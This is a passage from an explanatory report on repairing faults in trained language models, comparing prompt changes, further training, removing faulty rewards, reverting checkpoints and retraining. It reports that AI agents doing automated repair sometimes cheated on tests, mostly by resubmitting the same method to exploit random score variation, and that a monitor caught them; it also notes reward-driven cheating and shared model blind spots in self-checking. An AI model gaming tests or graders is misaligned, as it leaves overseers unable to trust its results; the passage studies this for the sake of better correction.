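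Automated repair adds another uncertainty because the agents may exploit the tests. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping random variation would raise its score. None of the cheating attempts became a final result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Claude models wrote the repairs, checked the code and judged many of the results, so a weakness they share could go undetected.

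### Choosing a correction

The options differ greatly in cost, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Option | Cost | Evidence | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Almost nothing | Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy prompt | The habit itself, since the parameters do not change |
| Train further on good data | About 120 examples in the best case; 50,000 were not enough in the worst | Nearly complete for emergent misalignment, partial for the junk posts | Part of the original fault, and losses in other skills |
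| Remove the faulty reward | Low, once someone has found it | A stricter grader from the start almost entirely prevented cheating | Everything the model has already learned from the reward |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Repeating all later training | An early Opus 4.8 checkpoint came close to the released model's alignment score | Faults older than the checkpoint, or in data that the developer reuses |
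| Retrain from scratch | Pretraining and everything after it | No direct test in these studies | Faults in the pretraining data |

Changing the prompt is a sensible first step because it can reduce harm the same day. But it is a poor lasting fix for a downloadable model, because anyone who downloads the model can write their own prompts.

Further training is worth trying next. The experiments suggest that the data should cover the original fault as well as its side effects, because training on correct health advice did less to prevent insecure code than training on secure code did. Having agents search for a method need not be expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus GPU time. This works only for faults that a developer can already measure, because the agents need a score to improve.

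Removing a faulty reward is necessary if training continues, but it may not repair the existing model. OpenAI's removal of the goblin reward, for example, affects only later models. Continued RL with a better grader can help only if the model still sometimes produces the right behaviour.

If the model has lost answers it used to give, an earlier checkpoint is more promising, because it may still give them. The developer must have saved that checkpoint and must know roughly when the fault began. The cost is moderate compared with starting again. DeepSeek's estimate of $294,000 for all of R1's training after the base model is a rough upper limit on the cost of returning to the base for a model of that kind.

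Retraining from scratch removes everything stored in the old parameters, but the new model can learn the same fault again if it is still in the data. Ji and colleagues consider cleaning the pretraining data effective but not cost-effective. A developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint or starts again also needs to remove the faulty model's text from the training data.
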